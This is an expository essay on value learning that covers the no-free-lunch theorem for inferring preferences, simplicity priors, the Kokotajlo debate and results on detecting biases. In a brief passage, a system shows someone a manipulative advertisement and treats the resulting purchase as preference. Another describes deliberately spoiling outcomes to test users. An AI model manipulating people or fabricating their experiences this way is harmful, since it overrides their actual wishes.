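There is always some reward function under which the helper's policy is at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done.

Suppose the helper orders Alice's lunch for 30 days. Under one reward function, a cafe lunch is worth 1 and a donut 0, and under another, these values are swapped. If the helper orders g cafe lunches, its regret is 30 − g under the first and g under the second. These add up to 30, so at least one of them is 15 or more. An even split gives exactly 15 in both cases. A helper that concludes that Alice prefers the cafe and orders a cafe lunch every day risks a regret of 30, the worst possible. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann can say that a system acting on its inferred reward has near-maximal potential regret, although the inequality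 guarantees only that one of the two regrets is at least half the maximum.

Armstrong and Mindermann took their bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, which deals with an agent whose reward signal may be wrong in any way. The proof matches each true reward function, whose values run from 0 to 1, to its mirror image, 1 minus the reward. It also matches each way of corrupting the signal to one that cancels this reversal, so the agent sees the same signal in both cases and behaves identically. Over t steps, its total true rewards in the two cases add up to t, so it cannot do well in both. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the human planner replaces the corruption and the person's policy replaces the signal.

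The bound applies to a helper's worst-case loss, not its average loss. An observer who trusts the two-planner list and its 0.86 expects to lose only about four lunches in 30 by ordering from the cafe every day, compared with 15 by splitting the orders evenly. Hedging makes sense only for someone who doubts the list or needs to limit the worst-case loss.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not prevent an observer from predicting behaviour. Every compatible pair reproduces the same policy, so an observer can know exactly where Alice will eat tomorrow without knowing whether she will enjoy it. But in a new environment, different pairs can give different predictions, as the habit and temptation explanations do when the street is closed, and the observer can then rule out pairs that predicted wrongly.

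The theorem also does not apply to a restricted set of planners that leaves out the indifferent planner, because its proof needs that planner. It therefore does not contradict the 0.86 that the two-planner list gave.

A restriction may still not make the problem solvable. Everitt and colleagues also studied an environment where at most two states could give a false reward signal, good rewards were common, and the agent could move about freely. They constructed situations in which an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule loses 1 − 1/n of the available reward at every step in the long run, where n is the number of states whose signal might be false. With ten such states, the loss is 90%. The agent settles on the state that looks best and cannot find out that it is one of the two false ones.

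They suggest giving the agent evidence about a state from elsewhere, such as by letting it watch a person who knows the true rewards. But they warn that the impossibility returns if all the evidence could be false in a consistent way, and cite Evans and colleagues on how a person's systematic errors could mislead such an agent.

The theorem also doesn't cover evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who holds a full house of kings and tens. Her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, believe from his manner that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but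 both are consistent with her decision to call.

If she were a computer program, reading her code could settle the question. One version of the program calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance. For a human player, someone would have to establish what the corresponding patterns in her brain represent.

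Even knowing an agent's whole algorithm is sometimes not enough to identify its preferences. In an informal post about the result, Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. Armstrong finds three natural readings of this full algorithm. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys.

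One reader replied that biological evidence could settle the question for a real organism. If the agent's evolutionary fitness fell whenever the outsider pressed the switch, the switch was probably damaging the agent. This adds new evidence, but it also assumes that an organism tends to want what increases its fitness, which Christiano had already rejected for people.

### Is the theorem trivial?

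Readers may suspect that a theorem with a one-line proof has little content. Everitt and colleagues wrote that their version was "not surprising", since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the signal and the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that theirs is unsurprising too. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper found little novelty in the theorem, because the planner plays the same role as the corruption in Everitt and colleagues' paper. Another praised the general set-up, which lets the results apply to a wide range of inference methods.

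The theorem is easy to prove, but it rules out some remedies. Once the list of biases is fully open, longer records, better prediction and new environments don't help, so a designer has to look at the assumptions about planners and rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where our judgement of a system's actions depends on such an assumption. The system shows someone a manipulative advertisement, the person buys the product, and the system concludes that the person likes it. The example has two possible planners, one always rational and one rational except under manipulation, and two possible reward functions, one constant and one that changes to favour the product once the person has seen the advertisement. The person's behaviour rules out only the always-rational planner with the constant reward function. Of the three remaining combinations, one implies that the system served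 the person's preferences, and another that it overrode them.

Some critics accept the theorem but doubt that it matters, because there are many natural assumptions to choose from. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. The negated pairs imply that the commenter wanted to be stabbed, and the indifferent pair implies that they did not care either way. To the commenter, this seemed reason enough to discard all of these pairs. The commenter later proposed scoring reward functions partly by how much value they give to what people actually do.

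Armstrong replied that any particular absurd pair is easy to reject, but a great many others would remain. A more specific problem is that a score favouring whatever people do would count Alice's walk as evidence for −R, because she ended up with a donut and under −R that is what she wanted. The assumption gives the right answer for the knife, where nobody suspects a bias, but the wrong one for temptation, which is one of the cases that made people want to infer biases.

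Another objection is that the argument proves too much. A commenter on *Is my result wrong*, a later post by Armstrong, said that changing a few words in the proof would show that computers do not contain files. A complete physical description of a computer does not mention files, yet nobody doubts that they exist. The commenter suggested defining files as what the file viewer shows when someone opens it, and values as what a person's actions serve better than most other possible actions would.

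The comparison is a good reply to anyone who concludes that people have no preferences at all. It also supports the theorem, which concerns what an observer can infer. The file viewer is an agreed way of interpreting the machine, and it comes from outside the physical description. The proposed definition of values would provide a similar way of interpreting people, but it is a substantial assumption about how well they plan.

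Armstrong sees less disagreement here than his critics do. In the same post, he describes exchanges in which he says that B does not follow without assuming A, and the other person answers that A is obviously true, so B is true. Both accept A and B, and they differ mainly in emphasis.

The emphasis matters when a designer assumes A without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a team training a program to detect clickbait, which is roughly whatever people are likely to click on but would not really want to read. The programmers collect examples and adjust the program until its classifications look right to them. At both stages they use their own judgement of what readers want, although it may feel like ordinary debugging. Armstrong does not object to this in familiar cases, where people's judgements mostly agree, but he expects the program to do poorly in unfamiliar ones.

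The theorem does not determine how many assumptions a designer needs. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong guesses that a few will probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a general preference for simple explanations fails here, although it makes inference possible despite many other no-free-lunch results. The reviewer who found the theorem unoriginal thought this argument was their paper's main contribution and advised them to give it more space.

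## Whether simplicity can replace the list

A designer who distrusts every short list of biases could allow all planners and give simpler explanations a higher prior probability. Some planners have to count for more than others, because an observer who weights them all equally learns nothing about Alice's rewards. Simplicity looks like an impartial way to choose which ones. Scientists likewise draw a straight line through a row of points, although countless wavy curves also pass through them. Armstrong and Mindermann give two short proofs and a conjecture against using simplicity to infer preferences.

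### Measuring simplicity in bits

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it in a given programming language. A row of a million sevens has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The complexity of a planner-reward pair, K(p, R), is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function.

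A simplicity prior halves the probability of a pair for each extra bit:

P(p, R) ∝ 2^(−K(p, R))

If two pairs are both compatible with Alice's policy, each gives that policy a probability of one. The likelihoods cancel, so the odds between the pairs depend only on their lengths. A pair 10 bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as probable, and one 20 bits shorter is about a million times as probable.

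Nobody can calculate these lengths in general. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) explains why with a version of Berry's paradox. If a program could calculate the complexity of any string, a slightly longer program could use it to print the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But the longer program would still be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the complexity of the string it prints. The simplicity prior therefore describes an ideal observer, like the one with unlimited computing power in Christiano's version of the problem. A faster computer will not help if even this observer can't find Alice's preferences.

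### What the two propositions prove

Armstrong and Mindermann start with six basic operations. The symbols come from the degenerate pairs, where p_π is the indifferent planner, p_g is the greedy planner, and R_π is the reward for following the policy π.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| f1(p) = (p, 0) | Adds a reward of zero to a planner |
| f2(R) = (p_g, R) | Adds the greedy planner to a reward function |
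| f3(p, R) = p(R) | Runs the planner on the reward function to get the policy |
| f4(p, R) = (−p, −R) | Negates both parts |
| f5(π) = p_π | Turns a policy into the indifferent planner |
| f6(π) = R_π | Turns a policy into a reward for following it |

Chaining these operations converts any explanation of Alice's walk into a degenerate one. Applying f3 to the explanation gives her policy, f5 turns the policy into a planner that always follows it, and f1 adds the zero reward, which gives (p_π, 0). Applying f3, f6 and f2 in that order gives (p_g, R_π), and then applying f4 gives (−p_g, −R_π).

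A language is *c-reasonable* if each of these three chains, and f4 alone, adds at most c bits to the complexity of any pair. The number c measures how much code the conversions take.

Proposition 7 is that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs lie within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy. The proof takes that simplest pair, whatever it is, and applies the first chain to it:

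K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

The other two chains give the same bound for the other two pairs.

By Proposition 8, any pair and its negation differ in complexity by at most c bits. Negating both parts of any pair adds at most c bits, and negating them again restores the original pair, so the bound holds in both directions.

Both proofs are valid for any c. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that c is small for ordinary languages. They point out, for instance, that the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that goes through the actions and stores the best one so far. But they give no figure for c, and they define a reasonable language as one whose c "we feel is intuitively low enough".

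### How much a few bits matter

Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, even a small difference in code length can decide the inference. Suppose that negating a pair takes 20 extra characters of code. At eight bits per character, that is 160 bits, so the prior odds in favour of the original pair are more than 10^48 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity cannot distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative. Under this prior, that follows only if the gap in complexity is close to zero. If the gap is larger, the prior strongly favours one of the two, and Proposition 8 does not establish which.

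Simplicity may favour the wrong pair of planner and reward. Suppose Alice always takes the step that brings her closest to the cafe. One program defines her reward as minus her distance from the cafe and her planner as maximising it. The negated pair defines her reward as the distance itself and her planner as minimising it. If the commands for maximum and minimum are equally long, the negated pair is one minus sign shorter. At eight bits per character, that difference gives odds of 256 to 1 that Alice wants to stay away from the cafe and fails at every step.

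So the prior can break the tie between a pair and its negation, which no observation of Alice's walks could do. But the result depends on the language's notation for subtraction, which has nothing to do with Alice.

One NeurIPS reviewer told Armstrong and Mindermann that the constant in their draft could be large and that they should provide an upper bound, but the published version doesn't give one. The constant's size matters because the number of programs doubles with each additional bit of length, so "among the simplest" might cover an enormous number of pairs.

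### Whether the endorsed pair is more complex

The two propositions do not cover the pair that matters most, the one people would endorse as a fair account of someone's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this pair's complexity is not close to the minimum among compatible pairs (Conjecture 9). They call most of their arguments for this qualitative, because formally defining the endorsed pair would probably already solve the problem.

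They argue first that describing human irrationality takes a great deal of detail. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. To specify a planner, one must include not just anchoring but also how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects each person. Judging such things feels easy, as recognising a face does, but that does not make it easy to program.

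They also argue that much of this detail comes from the person making the judgement, since people disagree about what is rational. As evidence that no simple rule leads from behaviour to preferences, they point out that philosophers and economists have long failed to find one.

Conjecture 9 needs more than a complex endorsed pair. A complete description of Alice's policy is complex too, and every compatible pair has to reproduce it. What counts is how much the endorsed pair adds. Besides the policy, it determines how much Alice loses through her mistakes in each state:

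B(s) = V_R^*(s) − V_R^{p(R)}(s)

This is the regret of her own policy from state s onward. For the endorsed pair, B might be zero on most streets and large on the corner by D2. For the degenerate pairs, B is trivial because the loss is the same at every step.

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a post from 2021, Armstrong puts the argument in one sentence: biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, even the whole policy. The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity makes this more exact. Up to a comparatively small correction,

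K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B | π)

where K(B | π) is the length of the shortest program that produces B when it is given π. The endorsed pair generates both π and B, so it can't be much shorter than this sum. If K(B | π) is well above c, the endorsed pair is more complex than the degenerate ones and Conjecture 9 is true. If B follows from π by some short recipe, this argument for the conjecture fails.

The reviewer who asked for a bound on the constant also objected that the draft assumed B was complex without justifying it. The explanation in the authors' response convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score.

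### Kokotajlo's reply

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued on the forum LessWrong that Occam's razor may be sufficient after all. His reply depends on the hypothesis, which he calls Occam Sufficiency, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy.

Proposition 7 is compatible with this hypothesis. The degenerate pair (p_π, 0) contains the policy, so a program for it has to generate the policy. If the shortest way to do that is to run the intended planner on the intended reward function, the program for the degenerate pair will contain the intended pair plus some extra code. An observer who searches from the simplest pair upwards will then reach the intended pair before the degenerate one.

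In the following illustration, with invented numbers, the conversion to the degenerate pair takes 20 bits. Proposition 7 holds in both columns.

| | Intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy | A shorter way exists |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest description of the policy | 1,000 bits | 900 bits |
| Intended pair | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Indifferent planner with zero reward | 1,020 bits | 920 bits |
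| Prior odds for the intended pair against the degenerate one | about a million to 1 | about 1 to 10^24 |

Kokotajlo then responds to the arguments for Conjecture 9. He grants that the intended pair is complicated, but says this is at best half an argument, because the simplest way of generating the policy may be just as complicated. He also does not accept that a pair must be more complex than the policy because it contains more information. Any method of generating something contains more information than its output, since many methods produce the same output. Yet the complexity of the output is by definition the length of the shortest method that produces it. In response to the long record of failure, he says physicists have not found a complete theory either, and few people conclude that simplicity is the wrong guide in physics.

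For the same reason, Kokotajlo thinks Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, which correspond to the planner and the reward function. Degenerate explanations are possible here too. One starts from an empty void and has a law that the actual sequence of events then happens. Another treats the whole sequence as the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. If the argument were sound, he says, it would show that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics.

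Armstrong answered in the comments that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which is like finding the policy. An unlimited reasoner with infinite data could finish that task, but would still have to decide how to divide a policy into wants and mistakes. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need their division into initial conditions and laws, because they want to know what would have happened under other conditions. With the void and the all-purpose law, the answer is always that events would have been the same, because changing the initial conditions changes nothing.

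Armstrong also compared the pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into the policy and nothing else of interest, and the other into the policy plus a large, detailed record of biases. If the record is even slightly independent of the policy, the second file must be larger. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, since under his hypothesis the biases are not independent of the policy. Armstrong agreed that a simple derivation of the biases from the policy might exist, but said that the claim needed support and that it counted against the claim that nobody had found such a derivation.

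The failure of philosophers and economists to find a usable recipe is only slight evidence for Conjecture 9, because a recipe can be simple in Kolmogorov's sense and useless in practice. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, one very short recipe consists of going through all the programs of the right length and taking the first that gives a planner and a reward function producing this policy. With programs of 1,000 bits there are 2^1000 candidates, so nobody could carry out the search.

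Better evidence comes from how human behaviour is probably produced. One commenter said they would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove everything they did. If people have no such function, the shortest program for a person's behaviour probably describes something else, such as the workings of the brain, and the planner and reward function have to be added to it. Kokotajlo expects the simplest account of a person to have many components, with debate over which ones an AI should respect and which it should improve on. He says he does not believe Occam Sufficiency but thinks the paper has not ruled it out. Conjecture 9 therefore looks more likely than not, though it has not been proved.

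Intuition is a poor guide to either side of this dispute. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong recalls that "Thor did it" sounds to most people like a simpler explanation of thunder than Maxwell's equations. A program for Thor would have to include a mind capable of anger, while the equations fit on a few lines. "Alice gave in to temptation" sounds simple in the same way, because the listener already knows what temptation is and supplies the details.

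### Other ways of measuring simplicity

The most obvious weakness of all these results is that complexity depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that some languages make their claim false. For example, a language could use the single symbol 0 for the endorsed pair and require a very long program for every other pair. Switching between any two languages changes complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and it is an open problem which languages count as reasonable.

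In prediction, a bad choice of language usually does little lasting harm. If a theory gives each observation half the probability its rival does, it loses one bit per observation, so a head start of 100 bits is gone after 100 observations. But compatible pairs all give the same probability to every observation of Alice, so a pair keeps whatever head start the language gave it. A designer who picks a language that favours the endorsed pair has put the answer into the prior, just like a designer who writes a bias list.

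Another suggestion is to penalise explanations that take a long time to run. Let l be the length of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and t the number of steps they need to produce the policy's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann consider l + log t and l + t as measures of complexity. Neither measure disadvantages the indifferent planner, because it never uses the reward function and so runs about as fast as the policy alone.

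The greedy planner is slower because it checks every action, and for each one R_π runs the whole policy to see whether the policy takes that action. With four directions, the policy runs four times. This adds only 2 bits under the logarithmic measure but could add a great deal under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the repeated runs by letting the planner read the reward function's source code, recognise that it merely wraps a policy, and run that policy once. This requires an extra assumption about what planners may read, which the indifferent planner does not need. Kokotajlo suspects that some penalty on running time is right for finite minds and says that the intended pair might be the best one by that measure, but nobody in the exchange shows that it is.

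Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner does not help either. A limit on the reward function still allows (p_π, 0), because a reward of zero is about as simple as possible. A limit on the planner still allows both pairs that use the greedy planner.

Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann, excludes all three degenerate pairs but not hybrids of them. For example, Alice might be indifferent before noon and follow her habits, then in the afternoon want each step for its own sake. A designer can choose the changeover time to divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion. The requirement also allows the negated version of the endorsed pair, because −p is about as complex as p, and −R about as complex as R. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most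 people who made this suggestion had no particular theory of planners in mind and simply wanted to escape the result.

A commenter on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an earlier, informal version of the result, proposed requiring a simple reward function and a planner that is effective at achieving it. This removes the negated pairs, since a planner that always chooses the worst option is not effective. But the same commenter noticed that the requirement tends to pick out things people pursue for the sake of something else. Money would be an example, since it is simple to describe and people are good at getting it whatever they want it for. Another commenter asked whether an AI should conclude that people want a terrible future if their actions were making that future more likely than random behaviour would.

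Whatever the merits of this proposal, the requirement that people be effective is an assumption about their rationality. Simplicity alone does not provide it.

It is less clear how far the result extends to regularisation, the methods machine learning researchers use to keep their models simple. Rohin Shah, who introduced the post when the AI Alignment Forum republished it, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but he thinks it suggests that other methods would fail too.

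### Angels and relativity

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong invents a rival to Einstein's theory of gravity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The angel theory may start with a low prior probability, but no experiment can change the ratio between the two theories' probabilities.

An engineer who believes in the angels will calculate the same orbits as everyone else, so it does no harm that observations can't change the relative probability of the two theories. Compatible planner-reward pairs also make identical predictions, so observations can't change their relative probability either. But here the difference matters, because a helper acts on the reward function alone. Two helpers that both predicted Alice's walk perfectly can still act differently, with one ordering her a cafe lunch and the other a donut.

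A commenter on the post illustrates this with coffee and heroin. An AI might infer that someone who drinks coffee every morning would prefer not to, and drinks it only because they can't wake up otherwise. Similarly, it might infer that people who avoid heroin really want it and are mistaken to avoid it, since anyone who tried it would probably go on wanting it. Either theory can fit all of a person's behaviour if the model of irrationality is adjusted to match.

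Simplicity can still help predict behaviour. If the observer has seen only some of Alice's walks, many theories fit them but make different predictions about her next one. Preferring the simpler theories can improve the prediction, and further walks will correct a bad guess. But if two pairs make the same predictions about every possible walk, no walk can show that the observer chose the wrong one.

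### Looking inside the agent

Inspecting the agent's internal algorithm gives an observer evidence that behaviour does not. The two versions of the poker program in Armstrong and Mindermann make the same call for opposite reasons, and an observer can tell them apart from the code if its variables mean what their names suggest.

An easier method with a human player is to watch how she plays when she already knows Bob's hand, and see whether she tries to win or to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but say it relies on many assumptions that people make about each other without noticing. One such assumption is that a woman who deliberately loses to Bob wants him to have the money, and does not have a negated planner.

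The post *Learning human preferences* separates three levels of knowledge. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the policy. *White-box* knowledge includes the algorithm, like having the source code with every variable name replaced by a random string. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds the labels, so the observer knows which module holds the beliefs and which holds the preferences. Armstrong considers simplicity very effective for getting from behaviour to an algorithm, but he denies that it can get from the algorithm to the labels.

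Suppose we require that beliefs and preferences be modules that both take in observations and both feed an action selector. We can still swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing this arrangement. We can also reduce both modules to wires that pass information along, and have the action selector do everything else the agent does. The result is almost exactly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than the sensible division because it doesn't require specifying where one module ends and the next begins.

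One commenter objected that dividing a program into modules usually makes it shorter. Programmers reuse a function instead of copying it, and a hockey match is easier to describe if the description separates what each team wants from how it plays, because the teams switch ends after the first period. Someone replied that the division that makes a program shortest need not be the one that separates preferences from everything else. Whether the two divisions coincide is an empirical question. If they do, an observer could discover preferences in the code, which is probably the best hope for replacing the list with simplicity.

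Another commenter doubted that any module has to correspond to preferences. Preferences may be something that observers calculate from many parts of the agent but the agent itself never calculates.

In *Anchoring vs Taste*, Armstrong compares two agents that behave identically when they value chocolate. Both are influenced by whether the chocolate contains nuts and by whether someone in a film they have just seen paid £0.01 or £100 for chocolate. In the first agent, information about the nuts passes through a particular internal component before affecting the valuation, while the film price bypasses that component. Armstrong counts the liking for nuts as a preference and the effect of the film as a bias. In the second agent, the routes are reversed and he reverses the labels, though he would not call this agent human.

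An observer who looks inside the agent can therefore distinguish two explanations that chocolate purchases alone could never distinguish. But the observer also needs the rule that whatever passes through this component counts as a preference, and the agent's wiring does not supply it.

### Normative assumptions

People judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to people as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation alone.

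The bias lists of Evans and colleagues are very strong assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for a weaker, minimal set that would still allow preferences to be learned from data. *Learning human preferences* offers some candidates. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, so a module that reacts strongly to every new observation probably doesn't hold the preferences. Others are that sudden changes in what someone wants tend to come with personal crises, and that red faces and shouting indicate anger.

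Armstrong estimates that two bits of information would exclude the degenerate pairs, but excluding their many near-copies requires more rules. He suspects that a designer who keeps adding rules will end up specifying the endorsed pair by hand.

He later suggested that an AI which already understood human concepts might need only an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. When a reader of *Preferences and biases, the information argument* asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, but that it would come much closer than other approaches and might be refined until it was correct.

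## Proofs for limited families of biases

Evans and colleagues allowed three types of planner, and the no-free-lunch theorem allows every possible planner. A designer can also choose a family of intermediate size, such as all hyperbolic discounters, which has infinitely many members that differ only in the constant k. Because a few numbers describe each member of such a family, researchers can prove what unlimited data would reveal about an agent in the family.

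Even if the family contains only one bias, an observer who doesn't know the agent's surroundings may never be able to tell from the agent's choices whether it has that bias.

### One possible bias in unknown surroundings

Suppose a customer eats every day at one of two cafes. Meals are good 90% of the time at the first and 50% at the second, but the customer has to learn this by eating there. The customer also sometimes misjudges meals, perceiving a good meal as good with probability u = 0.8 and a bad meal as good with probability v = 0.2. Biechy and colleagues call this a static bias because u and v stay the same whatever the customer expects.

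If a cafe's meals are good with probability μ, they seem good to this customer with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

For the first cafe this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and for the second 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. An unbiased customer would have the same experience with two cafes whose meals really are good 74% and 50% of the time.

Biechy and colleagues prove that these two customers also make the same choices with the same probabilities. In their model, a customer holds a probability distribution over how good each cafe might be. Each day the customer draws one value at random from each distribution and goes to the cafe with the higher value, a method called Thompson sampling. Both customers start with the same beliefs, so on the first day one is as likely as the other to choose a given cafe. Whichever cafe they choose, the meal is as likely to seem good to one as to the other,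 so their beliefs on the second day also have the same distribution. Repeating this argument for each day shows that any given sequence of choices has the same probability for both customers.

An observer who sees only the choices therefore learns nothing about whether the customer is biased. Biechy and colleagues checked this with 10,000 simulated histories of each kind, with up to 800 choices per history. Two machine learning classifiers and an estimate of the best possible rule were correct about 50% of the time.

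The result depends on the observer not knowing how good the cafes are. Suppose both customers initially consider every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and eat at the first cafe on the first day. They return the next day with probability 2/3 if the meal seemed good and 1/3 if it seemed bad, or (1 + ν)/3 overall, where ν is the probability that a meal seems good. This is 58% for the biased customer and 63% for an unbiased customer of the same cafe. An observer who knew that 90% of the meals were good could detect the bias by watching enough such customers, but an observer who doesn't know this can explain the 58% by a worse cafe. By contrast, even an observer who knows the surroundings perfectly can't detect a negated planner.

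With these values of u and v, the bias narrows the gap between the cafes from 40 percentage points to 24, but the first cafe still seems better, so a helper who recommends it is right whether or not the customer is biased. One of the biases that Biechy and colleagues simulated reverses the order. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the 90% cafe seems good 35% of the time and the 50% cafe 55% of the time. The customer comes to favour the worse cafe and behaves like an unbiased customer for whom that cafe really is better. To recommend the right cafe, a helper would need to know which kind of customer it is dealing with, and it cannot learn this from the customer's choices.

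### Making an option fail on purpose

Confirmation bias differs from a static bias because it depends on what the customer already believes. In the version that Biechy and colleagues study, a good meal always seems good. A bad meal seems bad with probability at most

C(1 − m)^p

where m is the share of good meals the customer expects, C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1. As m approaches 1, the customer stops noticing bad meals. This makes the customer surer of the cafe, which in turn makes the next bad meal even harder to notice.

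A customer can get stuck with an inferior option this way. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the starting beliefs about the alternatives, the customer has a positive probability of never leaving it. In one of their simulations, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck with an option that succeeded 50% of the time, though another succeeded 80% of the time.

The proof for static bias does not apply to confirmation bias. Under confirmation bias, the share of meals that seem good changes with the customer's expectations, so no cafe with a fixed success rate would give an unbiased customer the same experience. This does not show that the customer's choices reveal the bias, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer who only watches could identify it.

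An observer who can intervene can provably tell an unbiased customer from one with a strong confirmation bias. The observer picks a cafe that the customer already rates highly, sends the customer there for several days and makes sure that every meal is bad. An unbiased customer learns from this and stops going, while one with a strong confirmation bias hardly notices the bad meals and comes back.

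In the model, a customer's belief about a cafe is a tally of A good meals and B bad ones, and the customer expects a share A/(A + B) of the meals to be good. One simulation started with A = 5 and B = 1, or 83%, for the cafe under test. After 16 forced bad meals, an unbiased customer's estimate falls to 5/22, or 23%, while that of a customer who perceives every bad meal as good rises to 21/22, or 95%. The two other cafes stood at 33% and 38%, so the unbiased customer would probably switch to one of them and the biased customer would probably stay. An observer who had started with even odds could then tell the two customers apart from their next choice about 95% of the time. The proof guarantees that 260 bad meals are enough, which is far more than the 16 used in the simulation.

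A gentler procedure lets the customer choose the cafe and spoils the meal only when they pick the one being tested. It took 27 rounds to separate the two types equally well, but unbiased customers had an average of 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1.

These results come from a very strong bias. With the simulation's values of C = 0.01 and p = 2, a user who expects 83% successes recognises only about one failure in 3,600. As the bias weakens, the two types of user make more similar choices, and the test takes longer or fails. The proof also requires the user to be confident in the option before the experiment begins.

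Forced failures can be useless for detecting a static bias. If v = 0, a bad meal seems bad to both the biased and the unbiased customer, so spoiling meals does not help distinguish them. If v = 0.2, as in the first example, a spoiled meal still seems good to the biased customer one time in five. After one spoiled meal on the first day, that customer returns with probability (1 + 0.2)/3, or 40%, compared with 33% for the unbiased customer. Spoiling meals then provides some evidence, but Biechy and colleagues do not work out how many forced failures an observer would need.

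Even when it succeeds, the test only distinguishes between two models that the experimenter specified beforehand. Someone who eats at the cafe out of habit, or because a friend works there, would also return after 16 bad meals, and the experimenter would classify them as biased. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, changing goals, attitudes to risk and strategic behaviour could all explain real choices, and that their guarantees hold only for the assumed class of models. They also consider 16 failures in a row too disruptive for ordinary use and think fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

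### Agents that are still learning what they like

People also choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. A recommendation system records which films this viewer chooses, but not how much they enjoy them. What it can infer depends on how the viewer learns.

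We could assume that the viewer is a *no-regret* learner. Regret is the total enjoyment the viewer has missed so far by not always choosing the best option. For a no-regret learner, regret after T films is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per film shrinks towards zero.

Under this assumption, the system can find the best option simply by guessing that the viewer's favourite is whatever they chose last time. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 + f(T). With f(T) = √T and T = 10,000 films, the bound is 101, or about 0.01 per film. The method also works for an agent that moves between several states. The system copies the agent's last choice in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

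The system cannot learn how much better the favourite is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a viewer who chooses a thriller every time. The viewer has no regret whether thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0 or both are worth 1/2, and the record of choices is the same in both cases. Any estimate of the two values will therefore be off by at least 0.35 in one of the cases, measured as the distance between the estimated and true pairs. A longer record does not reduce this minimum error. Such a record does not help a system decide whether the viewer would accept a comedy to save some money.

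Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a better result from a different assumption. They suppose that the viewer always follows the softmax rule with a fixed, known α (they call it β), and that the viewer's estimates of the rewards converge to the true ones. The system can then work backwards from how often the viewer chooses each option. If p(a) is the share of choices that went to option a, the estimated difference between two options is

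R(a) − R(b) = (1/α) × log(p(a) / p(b))

If α = 1 and the viewer chooses thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, thrillers are worth about 1 more than comedies to the viewer. If α = 2, the same choices imply a difference of only about 0.5. Without knowing α, the observer cannot tell from the record whether the viewer has a mild preference and acts on it reliably or has a strong preference and acts on it carelessly.

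The frequencies determine only the differences between rewards, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also fix their sum. They prove that if the total error in the viewer's own estimates grows like √T, then with high probability the system's total error grows no faster than about √(T log T) once the viewer has tried every option. The system's average error therefore goes to zero. The bound is weaker when the viewer rarely chooses some option, because a small frequency is hard to measure accurately. They also conjecture that some method could predict the viewer's long-run choice probabilities with a total error that grows like √T.

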